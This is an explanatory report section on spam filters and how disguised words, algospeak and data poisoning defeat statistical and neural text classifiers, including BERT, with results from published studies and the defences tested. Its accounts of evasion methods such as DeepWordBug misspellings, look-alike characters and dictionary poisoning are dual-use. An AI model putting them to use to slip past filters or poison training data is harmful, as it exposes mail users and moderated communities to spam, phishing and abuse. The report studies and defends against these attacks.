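Graham's minimum count makes a word's score jump suddenly. A word that has occurred four times in spam and never in ham scores 0.4, the same as an unseen word. After one more occurrence in spam, it scores 0.99. Peters (tim_one, 2002) called the minimum count a crude device that gave the filter no confidence in a word below five occurrences and unlimited confidence from then on.

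Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a gradual transition:

f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word w, and p(w) is the spam probability calculated from them. The constant x is the probability assumed for a word with no data, and that assumption carries the same weight as s additional messages. When n is 0, the formula returns x, and as n grows, the result approaches p(w).

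The formula comes from the standard method for estimating the bias of a coin. Each message containing the word is a toss, and a spam message counts as heads. If the prior belief about the coin is a beta distribution with parameters u and v, then after q heads in n tosses the expected probability of heads is

(u + q) / (u + v + n)

Substituting s for u + v, s·x for u and n·p(w) for q gives Robinson's formula. When s = 2 and x = 0.5, the formula becomes (q + 1)/(n + 2), which is add-one smoothing of the estimated probability that a message containing the word is spam.

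Robinson suggested starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5 and adjusting both by testing. SpamBayes settled on an s of 0.45, according to Peters (2002). Bogofilter, another open-source filter, uses 0.0178 for s and 0.52 for x, as Debian's *bogofilter.cf.example* records. The table applies each rule to a word that has occurred only in spam, once per message:

| Spam messages containing the word | Graham | Robinson's starting values | SpamBayes | Bogofilter |
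|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

Robinson reports that using f(w) instead of p(w) made classification more reliable in every test, though the article gives no figures. The formula helps only after the filter has learned from a message containing the new spelling. Until then, it returns x, so it offers no more protection than a fixed default.

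### Ignoring words near the middle

A neutral word can still affect a message's score if the filter counts it. SpamBayes replaced Graham's combining formula with R. A. Fisher's statistical test, which compares the probabilities of the words in a message with those of a random collection of the same number of words. Each neutral word makes the collection larger, so the telling words stand out less. Two words at 0.99 give a message a score above 0.99 on their own, but adding twenty words at 0.5 lowers it to about 0.8.

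SpamBayes ignores every word with a spam score between 0.4 and 0.6. *Back to language issue (long)* (Peters, 2003) reports that nearly all testers found this worked better than counting every word, and adds that without the rule spammers would have a hole to exploit. With the rule, gibberish doesn't affect a message's score, but it still fills up the database if the filter trains on it.

Other filters ignore a wider range of words. By default, Bogofilter excludes those with probabilities between 0.125 and 0.875. SpamAssassin's classifier, which still builds on Graham's and Robinson's methods, excludes words within 0.346 of 0.5, a figure given in Apache's *Bug 5861*. The classifier's code, published on MetaCPAN, assigns no probability to unseen words. If the database contains none of a message's words, the classifier returns no score, and SpamAssassin relies on its other rules.

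All these filters thus end up dropping unseen words, even if they first assign them a default value. This keeps added nonsense from changing a message's score, but it also means that disguised words don't count.

### Falling back to a simpler form

Some disguises leave enough of the word intact for the filter to find a related entry. When a token is missing, Graham's 2003 filter looks up all of its less specific forms and uses the one whose probability is farthest from 0.5.

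The program looks for 17 alternatives to "FREE!!!" in a subject line. It combines "FREE", "Free" and "free" with three exclamation marks, one or none, and tries each form with and without the subject label. One of the alternatives, "FREE" in a subject line, had a probability of 0.9999 in Graham's database, the highest value the filter allowed, so the extra exclamation marks don't help the spammer.

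The fallback also helps with unusual capitals, but not with "fr3e" or "freee", because removing capitals and exclamation marks doesn't turn either into "free". It works only from a more specific form to a simpler one. Graham noted that the entry for plain "free" covers only lowercase occurrences outside the labelled places, when it ought to cover every occurrence. A word previously found only in capitals would therefore count as unseen in lowercase.

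For each word in the body of a message, SpamAssassin adds a lowercase version and a version without punctuation, even if the original word is in its vocabulary. It removes most punctuation inside words too, so "p.r.i.z.e" also produces "prize". This method fails when spaces separate the letters, because SpamAssassin discards tokens shorter than three characters. It also fails on "pr1ze", because the digit 1 isn't punctuation.

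### Could a filter treat unseen words as suspicious?

Counting unseen words against a message might catch spammers who write them deliberately, but it can also block legitimate mail. Suppose a spammer disguises both telling words in the two-word example. Graham's rule would catch the message only if the default score for an unseen word were above 0.75, since two words at 0.75 combine to exactly 0.9. The same default would block a short note whose only unusual words were the first name and surname of a new colleague, because the filter has no information about either pair of words except that both are missing from its dictionary.

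If unknown words had a suspicious default score, longer legitimate messages would be safer because they contain familiar words. A single token at 0.01 outweighs four at 0.75. False positives would mostly affect short notes from strangers, messages full of typing errors, and mail in languages that were rare in the filter's training data. Legitimate messages on new subjects would also be at risk. Popiel (2003), in *imbalance within ham or spam training sets?*, discusses a filter that has trained on 1,000 other legitimate messages when its first one about woodworking arrives, with unseen words such as "lathe". A suspicious default would count those words as evidence of spam.

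Tests with real mail gave little support for treating unknown words as strongly suspicious. Peters reported that another developer, Rob Hooft, had searched for the best settings of Robinson's formula and found an x slightly above 0.5 and a small s. Justin Mason of SpamAssassin found two good combinations. One had an x of 0.53 and an s of 0.05, which Peters took to mean that the odds were about even and the filter should give them little weight. The other had an x of 0.69 and an s of 0.32, so the case for a neutral default isn't conclusive. These experiments also date from 2002, and a higher x might work better on a collection with more disguised words.

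A narrower approach is to look for disguised words. When POPFile, an email classifier by John Graham-Cumming, detects that a sender has obscured a typical spam word, it adds an artificial word to the message and learns a weight for it like any other. This method doesn't treat every new surname as suspicious, but it works only if the program can recognise the disguise. Graham-Cumming reports an accuracy above 99.8%, which is also due to improvements in how POPFile parses the structure of emails.

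### Why a low rate of unseen words is no protection

Once a dictionary is large, ordinary text contains few unseen words, about one in 1,260 tokens for the English tweets. Losing so few words would hardly matter if they went missing at random, because most words have little influence on the score, and a typing error is as likely to remove evidence of ham as evidence of spam.

A spammer misspells the words that matter most to the score. The toy filter lets "Claim your free prize" through only if "prize" and at least one of "free" and "claim" are unseen. If each word had an independent one in 1,260 chance of being unseen, this would happen by accident in about one in 800,000 messages. A spammer who types "fr3e pr1ze" gets the message through every time until the filter learns the new spellings.

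## How many new spellings can an adversary use, and how much do they hurt filters in tests?

Once a filter has learned "pr1ze" from one batch of spam, it has a weight for that spelling, so the spammer needs a different spelling for the next batch. How long this can go on depends on how many spellings of the word people can still read.

### Counting the spellings

The smallest changes are the easiest to count. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, does so in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007), an essay about the opposite task of turning misspelled words back into correct ones. A word of n letters has n letters to delete, n − 1 pairs of neighbours to swap, n letters to replace and n + 1 places to insert a new one. With an alphabet of 26 letters, this gives:

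| Edit | Word of n letters | "prize" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | n | 5 | prze |
| Swap two neighbours | n − 1 | 4 | przie |
| Replace a letter | 26n | 130 | prixe |
| Insert a letter | 26(n + 1) | 156 | prizxe |
| Total | 54n + 25 | 295 | |

The total for "prize" is slightly too high because it includes five replacements of a letter with itself, which change nothing, and counts five other spellings twice. For example, adding a second "p" before the first gives the same string as adding it after. Without these ten cases, 285 new spellings remain.

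A second edit raises the number from 285 to about 37,000 different strings. That is less than half of 285 squared (about 81,000) because two changes usually produce the same string in either order.

A designer could store the single-edit variants of spam words. For a thousand typical five-letter words, this would add 285,000 entries, or about 8 MB in a simple dictionary that uses 28 bytes per entry. The two-edit variants would take about 1 GB. Some entries would also be wrong, because "price", "pride" and "prime" are real words one letter away from "prize".

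Look-alike characters allow many more spellings. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* describes a web page by Rob Cockerham, who listed 12 characters that could stand for the letter I, including the digit 1 and several accented letters. If every letter of "prize" had 12 forms, there would be 12⁵, or 248,832, ways to write it without adding or removing characters. Cockerham's total for "Viagra" was 600,426,974,379,824,381,952. Reaching that number by substitution alone would take about 2,900 forms of each letter, so he presumably counted other changes too.

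No list can contain every variant, because a misspelling can be any length. People recognise "priiize" however many times the writer repeats the "i". A rule that shortens repeated letters covers all those spellings at once, and commercial filters have relied on such rules. According to ITWeb, one product from the security company Sophos could detect more than 5.6 billion disguises of "Viagra". Stored as a list, they would take up about 157 GB. They are about one in 100 billion of the spellings that Cockerham counted.

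The number of spellings a spammer needs depends on how many messages they send. If a program sends a million messages and picks a random single-edit variant of "prize" for each, every variant will occur about 3,500 times, so the filter has plenty of chances to learn them all. With two-edit variants, each spelling occurs about 27 times, and with look-alikes, about four times. If the program combines single edits with look-alikes, nearly every message has a different spelling.

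Spammers in 2003 seem to have used far fewer. Route Fifty's *50 ways to please your lover, and other spam tricks, continue* (2004) reports that Commtouch, an antispam company, found just over 50 spellings of "Viagra" in mail from 2003.

Most misspellings will not be in the filter's vocabulary. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that there are about 8 billion (26⁷) seven-letter strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. This comparison understates the chance that a misspelling is another real word, since words resemble one another more than random strings do, but the neighbours of "prize" show that only a small minority of misspellings are real words.

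### What readers can still understand

A disguised word is useful only if the recipient can read it, and people are good at reading misspelled words. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, note that people read words with jumbled inner letters very accurately. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which swapped letters slowed readers by about 11%. Hanrahan (2004), in *Spammers, Human Mind Do Battle Over Spelling*, reported a warning from Commtouch that spammers were using this ability to get past filters.

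Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, also checked how the changes they used to attack classifiers affect readers. They took 200 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Earlier raters had labelled half of the comments toxic (likely to offend or harm). Ten native English speakers rated 80 comments each. Every comment received two ratings in its original form and two in its altered form, and no rater saw both versions of the same comment.

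The original seemed more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant at the 1% level. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their changes probably didn't hide the toxicity from readers. But half of the comments had little toxicity to begin with. If all 28 comments that make up that 14% came from the toxic half, the changes made more than a quarter of the toxic comments seem less toxic.

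Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, had three crowdworkers judge the readability and meaning of each of 50 altered tweets, and used the majority view. The workers found 35 of the altered tweets easy to read, nearly as many as the 37 in the original versions. But only 31 kept their full meaning, while 17 kept part of it and two lost it. In one of the failures, the program had replaced "shut" with "walked". A test of readability alone would miss this kind of damage.

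*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes an experiment with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, disguised to five different degrees. Detection and understanding both fell as the disguises became heavier. Both partly followed an S-shaped curve, falling slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An adversary wants detection to drop before understanding does, but the experiment can't show how far that is possible with human readers, because it used seven language models in their place.

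A spammer can confuse more readers than most writers can and still succeed. An offer sent to a million people may make money even if most of them can't decipher it, but an insult aimed at one person fails if that person doesn't understand it.

Some tricks hide a word from a filter without changing what the reader sees. Graham-Cumming, who analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004, describes spammers splitting words with invisible comments in a message's formatting code. A filter can delete the comments before it looks for words, and spammers were already using them less.

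Misspellings also leave other evidence unchanged. Some of the strongest clues in Graham's spam examples came from the headers, which don't change when the sender misspells "prize". A link has to lead to the right website, so the spammer can't misspell its address freely, although 10% of the spam in Graham-Cumming's collection obscured web addresses. A filter can also check how much spam a sender has sent before. The experiments below tested classifiers on the text alone, so they probably overstate how well the same misspellings would work against a complete mail system.

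### Words that readers have to learn

Some unfamiliar words are invented rather than misspelled. On social platforms, people use *algospeak*, altered or coded language meant to get past automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, lists "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", "seggs" for "sex" and "Opposite of Love" for "hate". *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of dialect in New Zealand, summarises earlier research in which TikTok users wrote "str8" for "straight" and "leg booty community" for "LGBT community".

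Most English speakers can work out "str8" the first time they see it, but they would probably need an explanation or several examples to understand "leg booty community". Someone who misspells words can therefore invent a new spelling for every message. A coined term works only after its audience has learned it, so people have to keep using the same one, and the filter can learn it too. With SpamBayes's settings, a few spam messages are enough for the filter to learn the term.

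A classifier can learn a misspelling just as easily once many people adopt it. Kurita and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on about 1.8 million comments and published the 100 words that it associated most strongly with toxicity. Four of them were swear words in which writers had, for whatever reason, replaced some letters with asterisks.

Other coined terms cause a different problem because they contain no unseen words. A filter that counts single words would treat "Opposite of Love" as an ordinary use of "opposite" and "love". To learn the phrase, it would need a separate entry for it, and adding phrases makes a dictionary grow quickly. Dog whistles, which *Stronger Together* describes as coded political language aimed at one group without provoking another, may also contain no unusual words.

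A filter that learns a coined word can also hurt people who use it innocently. *Stronger Together* lists "yt" as a term for white people, but it is also a common abbreviation for YouTube. People use algospeak to talk about sensitive subjects as well as to break rules, so a filter that learned to block "unalive" might silence someone writing about a friend's suicide.

### How much detection falls

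Kurita and colleagues measured the damage to several classifiers, including logistic regression on a bag of words. They assumed the attacker could not see the classifier's weights or scores. Their program used a separate collection of public comments to find 50,000 words associated with toxicity, then altered those words in the test comments. It jumbled their inner letters, substituted look-alike characters, or swapped in similarly spelled words. It also repeated harmless phrases from each comment at its end to dilute the toxic part.

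The classifier's recall, the share of toxic comments it detected, fell from 82.2% to 34.4% on a test set of 64,000 Wikipedia comments. On 860 tweets, recall fell from 62.1% to 24.6%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because some obviously toxic words weren't on the attacker's list.

Misspelling probably caused most of this loss, but Kurita and colleagues measured the effects of misspelling and repetition separately only for two neural classifiers. For BERT, altered words alone reduced recall on the Wikipedia comments from 91.4% to 60.8%, while repeated phrases alone reduced it to 88.2%. Repetition may affect logistic regression more, because it adds a word's weight each time the word occurs.

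The attack also changed more words than a person would need to. In the published examples, it altered "needs", "whose" and "nothing", which contribute little to a comment's toxicity. Someone who disguised only the insults would produce a more readable comment and might lower its toxicity score nearly as much.

As a defence, Kurita and colleagues propose a contextual denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to predict the original word from an altered one. It uses the surrounding words as well as the letters, because some altered spellings are real words. "Duck" can stand for a swear word in an insult, but not in a sentence about a duck swimming. Whoever trains the network has to know what kinds of spelling changes to expect, but doesn't need the attacker's list of words.

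A classifier built on this network detected 64.2% of the toxic Wikipedia comments when the attacker only altered words, slightly more than BERT. It did worse than BERT against repeated phrases, with a recall of 81.0%. Training both classifiers on altered comments and averaging their probabilities gave the best result, raising recall under the combined attack to 79.9%. This recovered much of the loss, but BERT alone had detected 91.4% of the unaltered toxic comments.

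### When misspellings make mail look like spam

Gao and colleagues tested a neural spam classifier that replaces every unseen word with the unknown symbol. They trained it on 26,972 messages from the Enron spam collection, which combines spam with legitimate mail from employees of the energy company. The classifier labeled 96.4% of the test messages correctly. Their attack program, DeepWordBug, queried the classifier to find the words that most affected its decision and misspelled them. With up to 30 edits per message, accuracy fell to 25.8%.

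The messages averaged 190 words, so the attack changed about 16% of a typical message. Accuracy depended heavily on which words were misspelled. Misspelling random words left accuracy at 67.8%, while Gao and colleagues' three other ranking methods left it between 39.1% and 56.3%. A ranking method from earlier research, which needs full access to the classifier, did less damage than random choice, leaving accuracy at 76.7%.

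Gao and colleagues altered legitimate messages as well as spam, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the spam got through. They found that 70% of the unknown symbols in the collection occurred in spam. The classifier therefore treated an unseen word as evidence of spam, and the attack was better at making legitimate messages look like spam than the reverse. This may also explain why random misspellings cut accuracy by 30% on this collection, but by no more than 11% on any of the seven others in the study.

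In the toy filter, if spam and ham contained equal amounts of text, naive Bayes would give a symbol with this distribution a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85. "Claim your free pr1ze" would score 0.95 instead of 0.1, and "Claim your fr3e pr1ze" would score 0.6 instead of −1.1, so the filter would catch both. But three typing errors or unfamiliar names in a legitimate message would add 2.55 to its score, more than cancelling the constant of −2.0.

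Even with the bias, some spam escaped. One message about refinancing went from a spam score of 1.00 to 0.14 after DeepWordBug misspelled only "news" and "thousands". The classifier mistook a legitimate message about a gas pipeline system for spam when 14 of its words were misspelled. That version began "sujbect woulg yuo hvae". Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would understand their altered messages, but they didn't test this, and the second example suggests that some would take effort to read.

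Gao and colleagues trained classifiers with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words, and the attack worked about equally well on all of them. Adding more correctly spelled words to a dictionary doesn't help a filter recognize a newly invented misspelling.

DeepWordBug needs the classifier's scores, which a mail service would not normally show to a spammer. An attacker might get round this by practising on a different classifier. In tests across several neural networks, messages altered to fool one network usually fooled the others too, reducing their accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. Having a person check uncertain cases wouldn't help much, because about 90% of the wrong answers on the Enron messages came with a confidence above 0.9.

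### Disguises from real posts

In the experiments so far, programs generated the misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo call these misspellings "synthetic" and those that occur in real text "natural". They use "hybrid" for real misspellings that researchers insert into correct sentences. Synthetic misspellings are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble what spammers write, since a person can choose a spelling that looks or sounds like the original word.

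The attack by Rusert and colleagues is closer to real use. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that existing classifiers labelled offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include offensive tweets that people had reported but classifiers had missed, though users had probably deleted some for other reasons. Their program learned from these tweets which words occurred in similar contexts and could replace each other. It used a substitute classifier to choose replacements, so it didn't need to query the target. The replacements included misspellings, such as "dispicable" for "despicable", and different words, such as "baboon" for "pig".

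Before the attack, five classifiers detected between 54% and 69% of the 240 offensive tweets in one test set. The attack lowered detection by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the version of the attack. A classifier based on BERT dropped the most, from 69% to 23%. On a second set with 3,002 offensive tweets, the classifiers detected 82% to 99% before the attack and 33 to 69 points less after it.

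Unseen words don't explain all of this loss, because many of the replacements were familiar words. Crowdworkers also found that only 62% of the tweets they judged kept their full meaning. Some of the loss may therefore not be error, because if the program replaced an insult with something milder, the classifier may have been right to accept the new version.

Rusert and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that used look-alike characters. It reduced detection by 37 points on average, but by only 7 when the classifiers first converted unusual characters back to standard letters. Look-alikes account for an enormous number of possible spellings, but one conversion table can reverse many of them.

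It is hard to tell how often spammers disguise words in practice. Graham-Cumming found simple text tricks in 20% of spam, while Sophos reported disguised words in up to 80%. The Sophos figure includes tricks with formatting code, and the company was selling a product to detect them. Both figures are too old to describe present-day mail.

### Results with newer classifiers

Character edits still fooled BERT in a recent test. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DeepWordBug to alter tweets from a set of 6,425 about news events, which journalists had labelled as rumours or not. They assumed the attacker knew the classifier's details. The altered tweets fooled an undefended BERT in 56.9% of attempts. Replacing words with synonyms worked about as well, at 58.3%, so a classifier that could read every misspelling would still have a serious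 weakness.

Chai and colleagues then had a language model rephrase each tweet several times and averaged BERT's predictions for all the versions. The success rate of the misspellings fell to 16.0%, and to 12.1% with five classifiers instead of one. This suggests that the language model could usually interpret the misspelled words correctly.

A smaller experiment found hardly any damage. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 4,459 text messages. The classifier detected 66 of the 71 spam messages in the test set. They then applied a fixed series of mild changes to a few spam messages, replacing some letters with digits, adding spaces and putting a polite phrase at the end. In the examples they show, every message the classifier had detected as spam was still detected after the changes.

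Character substitutions made one spam message easier to detect. The classifier missed the original, giving it a spam probability near 0, but gave the altered version a probability of nearly 1. When Hummel and colleagues normalised the altered text first, the classifier missed the message again. Character substitutions can themselves be a sign of spam, and normalising the text can remove that sign.

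The results of Chai and Hummel can be reconciled. DeepWordBug searches for the words that matter most to a particular classifier, while Hummel and colleagues made the same kinds of changes without a search. They also looked at too few messages to estimate how often such changes succeed. The Enron experiment showed a similar gap between changing chosen words and changing random ones.

BERT and DistilBERT date from 2018 and 2019, and language models have become far more capable since then. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* tested large language models, and they still detected less misinformation as the disguises became heavier. But that result may not carry over to spam, because judging whether a post's claims are misinformation is harder than recognising "pr1ze" in an advertisement.

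All these tests also used classifiers that had stopped learning before the altered messages arrived. A filter in daily use receives new reports of spam and may give a new spelling a weight within hours.

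## Is it enough to keep adding new words to the dictionary?

In 2002, Graham argued that statistical filters would learn new misspellings automatically, because they recalculate their probabilities as new mail comes in. If spammers replaced the "o" in an obscene word with a zero, the new spelling would occur only in spam, so the filter would treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the original word.

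A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) supported this with spam probabilities of 0.9848 for "Viagra" and 0.9998 for "V1agra". These are odds of about 65 to 1 for the correct spelling and 5,000 to 1 for the disguised one. As natural-log weights, they are +4.2 and +8.5, so the disguise doubled the evidence against the message. People sometimes mention Viagra in legitimate mail, but they have no reason to write it with a digit.

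The gap was wider in Graham's mail than it would be in most people's, because he corresponded about spam and often received legitimate messages containing "Viagra". The 0.9998 may also be less precise than it looks, because the January 2003 version of the filter gave that preset value to any word that had occurred in spam up to ten times and never in legitimate mail.

Misspelled spam was easy to catch at the time. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spam messages, and the filter missed four. Two used words that were common in his legitimate mail, one was sent through an insecure web form that gave it innocent-looking headers, and one was a neutral note with a link. Graham decided that he could deal with misspellings later. But this was one person's mail, and as of August 2003 he had been seeing spam designed to beat statistical filters for only a couple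 of months.

Graham also expected personal filters to slow spammers down. If everyone uses the same filter, a spammer can install a copy and adjust a message until it passes. When each filter has learned from its user's own mail, the spammer instead has to send out a test mailing after every adjustment.

Giving each user a separate dictionary protects better against good words than against misspellings, because good words differ between recipients, while misspellings are missing from nearly everyone's dictionary. Even so, good words may not be hard to find. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004), who wrote POPFile, describes checking the uncommon words that appeared near his email address in public and finding that about 40% of them occurred only in his legitimate mail.

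### What has to happen before a filter learns a spelling

A filter can learn a new spelling only if the spelling appears again, someone labels the messages that contain it, and the filter retrains before the spammer switches to another spelling.

Suppose a program applies one of the 295 possible single-character edits to "prize" in each message, choosing at random, and users report 1,000 of the messages as spam. Ignoring the few edits that produce the same string, each spelling occurs

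1,000 / 295 ≈ 3.4 times

in the reports. Graham's original filter needed five occurrences before it gave a spam-only word a probability of its own, so the average spelling would still count as unseen. Some spellings would reach five by chance. If the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3.4, about 25% of them would, and the filter would recognise the disguised word in a quarter of the messages that followed.

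Lowering the minimum number of occurrences helps a lot here. With a minimum of three, which Graham was using by August 2003, the filter would recognise 66% of the spellings. With no minimum, it would recognise 97%. A single occurrence in spam is enough for SpamBayes's formula to give a word a spam score of 0.84. But if the program makes two edits and has 37,000 spellings to choose from, even a filter with no minimum would recognise only about 3% of them after 1,000 reports. It would take 185,000 reports for the spellings to occur an average of five times each.

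These calculations assume that all the reports go to one filter. Graham received 1,750 spam messages a month from many spammers. Even if a single campaign had sent them all, his personal filter would have needed more than two weeks to collect 1,000. Personal filters slow spammers down, but they also learn more slowly than a shared one. To get round this, Graham suggested that users share a list of words with high spam probabilities.

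Late labels are another problem. Graham planned to give every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, but people don't press them the moment a message arrives. Cormack (2006), in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, measured how this delay affects filters. Nine research groups submitted filters, which processed about 164,000 messages from four collections in order of arrival. In one test, the filter received the correct label of each message immediately after classifying it. In the other, the label arrived after an average of 500 to 1,000 further messages, equivalent to several days. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse when labels were delayed. The test covered every kind of spam, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from new spellings.

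Many phishing campaigns, in which the sender impersonates a trusted organisation to steal passwords, are over within a day. According to Google's 2019 slides *Deconstructing the phishing campaigns that target Gmail users*, bulk campaigns lasted 13 hours and small handmade ones 7 minutes, and 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), which measured visits to phishing pages over a year, found that the average campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim.

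A 13-hour campaign that starts at a random time of day has a 46% chance of ending before a filter with nightly updates can learn from it. Most campaigns are also too small to produce 1,000 reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Vast majority phishing and malware campaigns are small scale and short lived*, researchers from Google and Stanford analysed 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users and found that most campaigns had fewer than 1,000 targets. Advertising differs from phishing, since a seller of pills may keep going for months, but a filter has to deal with both.

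### A growing dictionary in daily use

One of the best-documented successes comes from VHA, an alliance of American hospitals. In 2003 its administrators installed Bogofilter with a single dictionary for more than 2,000 accounts. In *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, Blosser and Josephsen (2004) estimate that the filter blocked 98% to 99% of spam for over a year, even though spammers disguised words and added random ones. VHA also received legitimate mail about Viagra, because it negotiated the purchase of medical supplies.

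Users forwarded the spam that got through, and an administrator checked each report before training the filter on it. The mail servers collected the updated dictionary every night. The administrator needed to train the filter on only 15 to 20 different messages a day, because it could usually recognise similar messages after learning from one. The work took four hours a week, and the dictionary grew from 31 MB to 40 MB.

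So few corrections would not have been enough if every message had looked new to the filter. The filter also used evidence from outside the text. Blosser and Josephsen found that when a spammer sent only a link and a handful of words, each version worked at most once, because the filter learned the web address and the headers. The result is good evidence that a growing dictionary worked against the spam of 2003 and 2004, but it doesn't show how much the learned misspellings contributed. The 98% to 99% figure is an estimate from user reports, mail logs and manual inspection, since nobody labelled all the mail.

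Retraining also worked well in a controlled test. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on half a million messages from Hotmail users, found words that each filter treated as signs of legitimate email, and added them to spam. The attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the altered spam, the filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack.

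In that test, the attacker kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the filter had learned from it. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a filter could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists. They left misspellings, which are easier to replace than good words, to later research.

Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had degenerated into a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter writers, which statistical filters were supposed to prevent. He proposed letting the filter learn how best to split mail into tokens, as well as learning the weights.

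### Junk that fills the dictionary

If a dictionary accepts new words from incoming mail, anyone who can send mail can add to it. Random strings are the easiest way to fill it. SpamAssassin's default limit is 150,000 entries, and 150 messages with 1,000 random strings each would be enough to reach it if the filter trained on them.

Expiry limits how much memory junk can take up, but it may remove the wrong entries. It deletes the words that have gone unused the longest, so a flood of new random strings could push out old but useful spellings.

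Junk can also lower the filter's accuracy. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested this on a naive Bayes filter that trained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. He sent it messages with the headers of a real spam and a single random eight-letter word as the text. The filter classified each one as spam and added the word to its database. The filter estimates a word's probability in spam as the share of spam messages that contain it, so with 100 junk messages for every real spam, it underestimates the probability of a word found only in real spam by a factor of about 100.

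The filter caught 99.80% of 3,417 real spam messages before the attack and just under 97% after 341,700 junk messages. The attacker had to send about 3,400 junk messages for each of the 101 spam messages that got through. Graham-Cumming concluded that the attack works but is impractical, and that a filter can defeat it by deleting rare words or by not training on every message.

But deleting rare words can also remove useful misspellings. When a string has occurred only once, it is impossible to tell from the count whether it is junk that will never return or a new misspelling that will appear in many more messages. A minimum count of five would keep all of Graham-Cumming's random words out of the dictionary, but it would also exclude about three quarters of the spellings in the "prize" example.

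### Poisoning the weights

Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiments tested a different danger, evasion, which exploits the weights a filter already has. He added random words to a short spam message and found that only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. Then he sent 10,000 copies to one user, each with random words and a hidden image that reported back when the user opened the message. From these reports, a second filter learned a short list of words that could get the spam delivered. Graham-Cumming calls both methods poisoning, but this report uses that term differently.

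The second method fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. But a spammer can get the same information from a server that refuses spam on delivery, as VHA's did. Blosser and Josephsen accepted this risk because legitimate senders also learn from a refusal that their message didn't arrive. They planned to reconsider if spammers began to exploit the refusals.

A spammer can also turn a user's corrections against the filter. POPFile counts every occurrence of a word, so repeating a word that slightly favors legitimate mail ("ham") can outweigh everything else in a message. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added "one" to a spam message 1,000 times. The word was nearly neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, but each repetition multiplied the odds of ham by 1.15, and POPFile delivered the message.

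The user would then report the mistake, which would add 1,000 to the spam count of "one". To show the effect, Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each, and corrected POPFile's classification of all three. POPFile then classified a short, friendly email containing those words as spam, with a probability of 0.9998. They had chosen the words to match that email, but a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could use such words by chance. Limiting how many times each word counts per message would stop the attack.

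Nelson, Barreno and colleagues ran the most thorough test of poisoning in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes, which counts a word only once per message. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter on everyone's mail and correctly labels every attack message as spam. They also assumed that the attacker could write the text of messages but not choose their headers.

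Each attack message contained a whole dictionary. One version used the 98,568 words in a spelling checker, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues added 101 messages based on the Usenet list to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

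The effect on a single word depends on how common it is. SpamBayes calculates a word's score much as Graham's filter does, but without doubling the ham count, and then applies Robinson's correction for rare words. The table gives the results for three made-up words:

| Ham messages containing the word, out of 5,000 | Spam messages containing it, out of 5,000 | Score before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
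|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

The common word hardly changes, while the rarer one switches from evidence of ham to evidence of spam. A word that wasn't in the vocabulary becomes one of the strongest spam clues in the database. "Lathe", from the earlier example about woodworking, would count heavily against the first legitimate message that mentioned it. A filter that didn't add new words would avoid this last effect, but its existing words would still be open to attack.

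An attacker who controls 1% of the messages contributes far more than 1% of the text. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 Usenet attack messages contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At that ratio, the 101 messages would make up about three quarters of the text in the training set. Messages this long should be easy to spot, although Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to a size check.

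They also tested a more selective attack, which a contractor might use to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the rival's message is likely to include. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the target messages. This percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

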